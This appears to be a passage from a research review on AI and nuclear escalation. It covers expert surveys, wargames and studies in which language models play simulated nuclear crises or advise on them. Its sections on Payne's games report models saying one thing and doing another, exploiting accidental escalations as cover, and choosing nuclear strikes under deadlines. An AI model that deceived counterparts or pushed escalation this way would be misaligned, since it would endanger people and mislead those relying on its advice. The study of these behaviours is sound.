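| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Each state reviews how its own forces could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
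| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| The US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty ending production of material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

These cuts are relative to each person's own forecast, so they can be small in absolute terms. The median expert thought a crisis network would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster thought it would lower it by 0.1. Supporters of the network often mentioned the Cuban missile crisis. Doubters replied that some states do not use the hotlines they already have, and that a government could use a new one to mislead its rivals. The models of talk between rivals are compatible with both views. The AI measure combines an assessment with a halt, so the answers do not show which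 part people thought would help.

The survey did not ask how much AI itself adds to the danger. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 85 experts by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt. A large majority of the experts thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation, but this finding does not show how large the increase is.

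Nobody knows whether people can forecast nuclear war two decades ahead. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions settled within one to six months. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but if the estimate was right, there was still an 80% chance of no attack, so the outcome is only weak evidence about their judgement. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 how likely someone was to die from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

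The 2024 survey also included very few experts from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, although it covered several rivalries in those regions. Its figures show what mostly Western and South Asian specialists believe. Their ranking of the measures is probably more useful than the percentages, since both groups put the crisis network first.

### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

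A state's threats against a nuclear-armed rival are hard to believe, because carrying them out would probably lead to the state's own destruction. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver can still steer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer gives a state the same advantage.

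The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

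In the first experiment, with 800 British citizens, people who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more cautious about crossing Putin's line, which 20% strongly opposed, compared with 11% of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 citizens, used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was small enough to be due to chance.

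In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in each case, so automation did not make the threat more credible to them. But support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower (roughly ten people) when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can reason with it. They also suggest that an unprecedented machine might give politicians a better excuse for backing down.

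These results give states a modest motive to automate. The effect is weakest among the people closest to power. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to convince its rival of this. That is the hardest part of the strategy, because a rival cannot easily check that a computer has no override.

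Automation also has drawbacks for the state that uses it. In the first experiment, the public thought an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system, although members of parliament saw no clear difference. Both kinds of explicit threat increased public support for military spending and reduced it for nuclear disarmament, compared with the vague warning, as the security dilemma would predict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a state confident in its second-strike capability has less reason to take risks with AI in nuclear systems. The temptation to take those risks should therefore be greatest for a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike, or one that wants to seize territory and frighten others into accepting it.

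These experiments measure how the target of a threat might react, but they cover only reactions in Britain to a threat from Russia. No participant decided whether to build such a system, and the results don't show whether leaders elsewhere would expect the same reaction and act on it.

### What do players do in a race?

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of exercises in which people respond to an imagined AI crisis. In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 participants with no preparation spend two hours advising the US president while the organisers reveal the crisis in two stages.

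*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a race for AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. It reports on ten games with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI had transformed biological weapons or merely made existing methods more effective, and what kind of act would call for retaliation. Their highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks and earlier warning. These would help whether an outbreak was an attack or an accident, so a government could invest in them before settling those questions.

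In six other games, participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have reached AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried most about AGI's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

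This split resembles a result from Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the same two states race or hold back depending on how bad a disaster would be compared with winning. The participants all had the same briefing, so their disagreement suggests that a real government might be divided over which game it was playing. A rival trying to predict that government's actions would then have to guess which faction would win the argument.

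Both sets of games begin with a race already under way, and the organisers decide what China does, so they cannot show whether states would start racing. Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of very advanced AI, comes closer to showing this because players take both sides. Usually two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn the teams choose their policies and research without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret afterwards.

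*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it in private. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Players found cooperation difficult, and deception was common even after they agreed to slow down. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

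The games end differently from the simplest race models. In the Armstrong model the laggard accepts defeat, but in Intelligence Rising the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Katzke and Futerman had warned of such an attack. The thefts and attacks also fit a model by Root, in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Several teams also often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which casts doubt on the assumption that the race has a single winner.

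The weight this deserves is debatable, because the same three people designed the game, ran it, decided the results of players' unexpected moves, and then wrote down what they remembered. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and many players came from groups already interested in those risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. A facilitator who expects races to end in violence may make an attack easier to carry out than it would be in reality.

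### How do players handle a rival's AI in a crisis?

In four RAND games from 2025, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was responsible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. In the second stage, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were the cause. If the United States had already retaliated against China, it would have attacked a country suffering from the same problem. A hotline would have helped only if the Americans believed a Chinese denial.

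*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a randomised experiment to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes a crisis worse. In it, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group knew how far Purple relied on AI and the other did not. Purple's moves were fixed in advance and escalated from pressure on the ally to limited strikes, then to large conventional attacks that hit Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

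The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, though, the players who did not know about Purple's AI chose harder conventional strikes. Some of them argued that a strong blow would end the fighting sooner and make up for what they did not know about Purple's systems. The players who knew about the AI preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

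CSIS takes the similarities between the groups as evidence against the view that AI makes crises inherently more dangerous. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. Testing the view would require a comparison with a rival that has no AI, which CSIS lists among the improvements for future games.

The sample was also too small for a lack of difference to mean much. Each group had only 14 or 15 players. If 20% of informed players would choose a severe response, about 70% of uninformed players would have to do the same for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if knowledge of the rival's AI affected none of them, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would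 pass the usual test for significance.

CSIS also says that no security dilemma appeared, since players looked for diplomatic ways out. But a security dilemma needs two sides that react to each other, and Purple would have escalated whatever Green did. Both groups of players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the area. Unlike the leaders Jervis describes, who forget that their defensive steps look threatening, the players recognised that Purple might misread this as preparation for an attack, but they decided that the information was worth the risk.

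An earlier wargame, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), offers some support for fears about speed, because fast autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a conventional conflict. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show how determined they were, much as Putin does in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario. The report warns that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising human signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. A state that increases its weapons' autonomy to show determination could therefore make them more likely to miss such attempts by its opponent. The exercise was exploratory and had no comparison group, so it shows that such escalation is conceivable but not that human-controlled weapons would have avoided it.

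Players were also willing to use a secret advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a 2023 wargame study in which Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. Fearon suggested that both sides might become more cautious if they feared hidden flaws in their own systems. The groups in this study instead knew about a flaw in their opponent's system, which is more dangerous.

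### What can players who risk nothing show?

A nuclear attack by one group in ten is far more than history would suggest, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Players may attack more readily partly because they do not have to live with the consequences and because waiting is dull. But no government is known to have had such a hack available in a crisis, so the comparison does not fairly test whether players are reckless. Real leaders also face pressures that a two-hour exercise leaves out, such as exhaustion, political opponents and fear for their families, which could make them more or less careful.

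Differences between randomly chosen groups are more trustworthy than the overall level of violence, because they are not distorted if the lack of real danger makes all players equally bolder. This is the advantage of the CSIS design over Intelligence Rising, despite the small CSIS sample. The comparison could still be distorted, however, because uncertainty about a rival's AI may affect people more when they are truly frightened.

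Results also depend on who takes part. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 experiments in which members of the public and political elites nearly always reacted in the same direction, but other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear questions. In Schwartz and Horowitz's own study, the public found the automated threat more credible, but members of parliament did not. Few people have real experience of nuclear decisions, which is one reason the games are small and researchers have begun to give similar crises to language models.

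Wargames are better at uncovering problems than at measuring them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that no existing model or simulation can capture a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames crucial for that reason. In the CSIS game, for example, some players realised that cutting Purple's communications, a normal wartime tactic, would leave its AI with old information, so the AI would give Purple's leaders worse advice. Military planners can check for that danger without knowing how often it would arise.

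## Simulated crises played by AI systems

A language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times. Researchers have used language models as cheap stand-ins for human players, and to find out how the models would behave if a government asked them for advice or let them act. The second use matters more here, because a model that predicts human behaviour poorly could still influence a real crisis through its advice.

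### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where a single model played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack. Each model was run ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

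All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 simulated days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it," and it used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

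Every model also built up its countries' armed forces in every scenario, although the rules allowed disarmament and gave it political benefits. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms-race dynamic, but it is only partial evidence of one because they measured whether countries armed, not whether each armed in response to the others. Some countries had conflicting goals from the start and might have armed whatever their neighbours did. A few of the models' written explanations do fit a reaction to a rival. In one game, GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had just acquired nuclear weapons.

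*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis. The experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same choices, which did not include nuclear weapons.

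GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The simulated teams hardly ever argued, and Lamparth and colleagues describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that every member was a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to its choices. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for human players. In RAND's games about a Chinese AGI programme, one of the more useful findings was that people with the same briefing split into two camps.

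### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

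In every turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. In *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the study, Payne (2026) explains that he was interested in how far the models would trust each other, so he let them say one thing and do another, and gave them a memory of past shocks.

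The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with an action up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident learned that the change was accidental.

The table shows how many times each model reached each level of escalation. Every model has 14 appearances because a game against its own copy counts twice.

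| Highest level reached was at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threat to destroy cities | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Full nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, which is the source of the widely repeated 95% figure. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) presents it as a figure for threats, while Payne calls it tactical nuclear use. His count includes every step from the first nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities. It also appears to include actions that an accident made worse. The figure may therefore overstate how often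 the models deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

Rivals backed down after only 25% of the 268 threats and attacks at the nuclear level. The rate fell to 18% for actions at the level of tactical use or above, and a narrower count in the paper's appendix puts it at 4 cases out of 28. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he does not report how often rivals backed down after an ordinary conventional move. If they did so 10% of the time, nuclear threats worked fairly well, but if they did so 40% of the time, nuclear threats made rivals less likely to back down.

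### Deception and deadlines

The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 kept to their announcements about three quarters of the time and Gemini half the time. Claude was mostly honest when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its more severe actions. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

In Payne's simulated crises, two copies of Claude found each other credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 and its copy also found each other credible, but they played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini and its copy distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level in the first turn. Payne suggests, based on the Claude game, that credibility can speed up a war, but the other two games do not support this. Escalation seems to depend more on what each state believes the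 other is willing to do than on whether it trusts the other's statements.

Deadlines had the strongest effect, especially on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that level every time. In one of these games, a contest over mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

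The model's better results under deadlines could be luck, since a difference that large in 12 games would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The change in its behaviour is harder to attribute to luck. Even if the game against its own copy counts only once, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But as Payne acknowledges, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, such as the overthrow of the government, so the deadlines may not have caused the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether they did.

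The result would be worrying if it held up, because an arms race can set a deadline for the side falling behind. The result also means a test without time pressure could make a model look safer than it is.

Opponents failed to predict GPT-5.2's change of behaviour. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's 18 turns of restraint when it predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. Across the tournament, between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts greatly underestimated what the rival then did.

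### Accidents that looked like attacks

The simulation imposed accidental escalations in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The prompts invited the side that had the accident to consider telling its rival, but no model plainly said that an escalation had been unintended. Jacobs's news report on the study, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly treats these escalations as the models' own choices.

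Several models looked for ways to benefit from accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it unpredictable and that this created an opportunity. Gemini planned to use its undeserved reputation for recklessness to keep territory. In one game, Claude treated an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the rival might see both as parts of one strategy. In another, Claude expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

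The models took their opponents' accidents as evidence of bad character. When an accident made one of Claude's actions more severe, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by character and overlook circumstances.

The suspicion was often reasonable, however. Suppose 10% of a state's nuclear-level actions go wrong, and every accident exceeds what the state announced. Suppose the state also deliberately exceeds its announcements in 60% of the remaining cases, roughly as Claude did at the highest levels. When a rival sees the state exceed an announcement, the chance that it was an accident is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16%. If the state deliberately exceeds its announcements in only 10% of those cases, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate, the chance is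 about 53%.

A state that regularly understates its intentions loses the benefit of the doubt when it has a real accident. An admission from Claude might not have done much good, while one from GPT-5.2 could have. Neither model could prove that an accident was real, because the simulation offered only announcements that the other side could not check. The experiment shows that these models kept quiet when an admission would have been hard to believe, but not what they would do if they could support it with evidence.

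Accidents also seem to have caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been warned of an imminent attack. The other two followed decisions by GPT-5.2, and the paper contradicts itself about what GPT-5.2 chose. According to the main text, it chose a less severe option both times and an accident escalated that to full nuclear war, but several footnotes say that it chose full nuclear war. The main text is probably right, because in one of these cases GPT-5.2 described its decision as tactical strikes limited to military targets, which matches the less severe option.

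In that case GPT-5.2 was three steps below full nuclear war. If accidents of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the chance of an accident causing full nuclear war was only about 2% to 5%. In the other case it was one step below, so any accident would have caused one. Payne thinks GPT-5.2's training may have kept it from choosing the last step. If so, that restraint gave little protection once the model had escalated to a point where one malfunction could start the war anyway.

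### A benchmark of nuclear advice

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of having them fight each other. The team comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that Rivera and colleagues list among those developing military decision systems for the US government. Two specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by putting in different real countries and adding sentences meant to influence the decision. Eight models each answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

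In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Picking at random would give 40%. Nearly all of the models' nuclear answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

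The models' recommendations also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this is not necessarily a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some openly rely on early nuclear threats. The questions were about what each country should do, so the results do not show whether a model advising Washington would also expect more nuclear threats from North Korea, which would matter more for misperception.

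The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, although at least four agreed on 67%. Complete agreement is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time would give five identical answers on only about 42% of questions. More troubling, on 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. An official who asked such a model only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

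### Would the models accept arms control?

Caution in a crisis was not associated with support for arms control. Claude was among the models least likely to recommend a nuclear option, but it advised against cooperating with arms-control agreements in 54% of its answers, more often than five of the other seven models. GLM advised against cooperation most often, in 72% of answers, and ERNIE least often, in 41%. The advice again varied by country, and on average the models recommended that North Korea and Israel refuse in more than 80% of answers, compared with 60% for the United States.

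These refusals probably make the models look more hostile to agreements than they are, because the main test allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above", and the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is how most real negotiations begin.

The wording of the arms-control questions may also have affected the answers. Every question included an extra sentence or phrase giving the view of local officials. In the example the paper prints, which asks whether Russia should join a ban on nuclear tests, officials warn that joining might give rivals an advantage. No version of the questions omitted these views, so the size of their effect is unknown.

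When asked whether to start building nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. This contrasts encouragingly with the build-ups in Rivera's simulation, but it may not extend to AI-enabled weapons. Most countries have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the example question on this subject mentions that treaty. No comparable treaty covers military AI, so a model would have less reason to advise against building AI-enabled weapons.

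### How much comes from the rules of the game?

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, but recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers on escalation. A game gives the model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, but a rate of one in 10,000 per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 0.4% of 40-turn games. Most of the gap must come from the situation in which each study placed the model.

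Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any concession would have widened the gap between the two sides' actions and lost territory for the side that made it, so it is not very surprising that no AI system made one. Payne also concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage in a nuclear crisis, but the rules largely built that advantage into the game.

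The rules also left out second-strike capability. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war in the same turn. If only one did, it could win outright before its rival could respond. A game in which the victim always retaliated would better test whether fear of retaliation restrains the models.

Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, the country would lose its allies if it backed down. In the scenario where Gemini chose full nuclear war, it was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Gemini may have chosen war simply because the briefing seemed to call for it.

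Payne responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that the three models behaved very differently when given the same material, so the briefings cannot have dictated the outcome. The first-strike scenario supports his argument, since Claude identified the intelligence about an imminent attack as uncertain and began by standing down. The differences between the models are therefore more trustworthy than the overall amount of nuclear use, as with human wargames.

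Another gap is that Payne's games had no human players. The models used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have since 1945, and he takes this as a sign that the taboo against nuclear use constrains them less. But human players in wargames also use nuclear weapons more readily than governments have. Unless officials play the same game, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the game. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison.

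It is also unclear why the models escalate when they do. Rivera and colleagues suggest that academic writing deals more with how conflicts escalate than with how they calm down, and that the models learned from it. Payne mentions two possible causes, Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable and the models' lack of fear. None of these explanations has been tested properly. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute, and they also say that the cause is unknown.

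The results also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have already replaced the three models Payne tested, as he expected. One generation can make a big difference. In Rivera's simulation, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least. Language can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by R. Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

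### Can instructions make the models more cautious?

If the set-up has so much influence, a government might be able to make a model safer by changing its instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by repeating the neutral version of Rivera's simulation with a single small model, Mistral-7B. They scored each action by its severity and compared the averages:

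- Telling the model to think about de-escalation before each decision lowered the average score by 57%.
- Telling it to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking a rival lowered the score by 28%.
- Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by 8%.
- Turning down the setting that controls how random the model's answers are lowered it by 48%.

Nuclear actions occurred in about six in ten simulations without the de-escalation instruction and in none with it. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

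That conclusion goes too far for a study of one model. The researchers chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than Rivera's models, but it apparently did not. Its average escalation score before any changes was 6.4, compared with 9.8 for GPT-4 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 in the same scenario. Some escalation also remained after every change.

A bigger problem is that all eight countries received the same instruction, but a real government can instruct only its own systems. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost to every other model it faced. Those games favoured aggression, but military exercises might too. A government that saw its cautious system lose repeatedly in exercises would be tempted to remove the instruction, much as teams in the race models give up safety to avoid losing. Elbaum and Panter did not measure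 whether their more cautious countries still achieved their goals.

Instructions can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues told their models that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. In the benchmark, DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and GLM recommended nuclear options more often, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, when told that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. The other five models showed no significant change.

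Turning down a model's randomness is useful because it makes the answers more repeatable. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and it can hide how close the model was to recommending something else. An official would learn more by leaving the randomness on, asking several times, and looking at how much the answers differ.

### From advice to decisions

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic worry is that they will influence the people who do. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials might come to rely so heavily on a model's advice that they approve it with little thought, so that the model effectively makes the decisions. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist quoted by Jacobs, expects the temptation to rely on models to be strongest when officials have very little time to decide.

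Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems can already do this kind of harm. They think AI could reinforce leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation, and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

None of the four main experiments tested how a model's advice affects officials' decisions, because no official received such advice and then had to decide what to do. An official might reject a reckless recommendation, or might never ask a model for advice. A wargame could measure the effect by giving some teams an AI adviser and others none. The next steps that Jensen and colleagues list include research on how people and models work together.

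Such a study would need to give both sides AI advisers. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in about 14% of the benchmark's escalation answers. If two rivals each asked one question, and their advisers independently gave such answers at that rate, the chance that at least one rival would receive that advice would be about 27%. Peace would then depend on officials in both capitals being willing to overrule it.

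## What states are building and how they justify it

No nuclear power has announced that a language model advises its leaders on nuclear use. Government disclosures are scattered through contracts, speeches, budgets and strategy papers, and most are American because the United States publishes far more about its armed forces than China or Russia does. Counting announcements would therefore make the United States look the most eager to automate, even if its rivals had gone further in secret.

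### AI in nuclear warning and command

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking possible missile launches and people interpreting the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that estimates whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The aim was to reduce false tracks.

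In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into alerts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Each alert would have a confidence score and appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises, or into "automated workflows". The project is for missile defence and threats in space, but it is reasonable to infer that its alerts could also reach the people who judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, since both jobs use many of the same sensors.

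Other American uses are more mundane. The Air Force wants AI to help manage maintenance data on its Minuteman III missiles, which is now spread over about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads the command responsible for US nuclear forces, says it is integrating AI and other technologies as it modernises, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. But Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

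In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The promise covers warning as well as launch, because it includes actions that inform the decision. But people can defer to a machine too readily. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

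Better warning software could make this problem worse. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack is 0.1% a year, and a warning system never misses one but raises a false alarm once every ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about 9% would be real. An officer who believed an alarm would still be wrong ten times out of eleven, and after decades without an error, he would have learned to believe it. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because the system was new. An alarm deserves more weight in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely. Developers would also have to train such software on simulated nuclear attacks, because they have no recordings of real ones.

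Much less is public about China. In its 2024 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon said that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and was working towards a posture in which it could launch on warning, before an enemy's missiles landed. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Together these suggest that China has a motive to use AI for nuclear warning, because launching on warning leaves only minutes to decide, but they do not establish that it has built such a system.

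Russia has been more open about unusual delivery systems than about its command network. Vladimir Putin announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear torpedo, although outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. These systems would not necessarily use AI to decide on an attack, but they would have no crew on board to notice a mistake.

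### Perimeter and the temptation to automate

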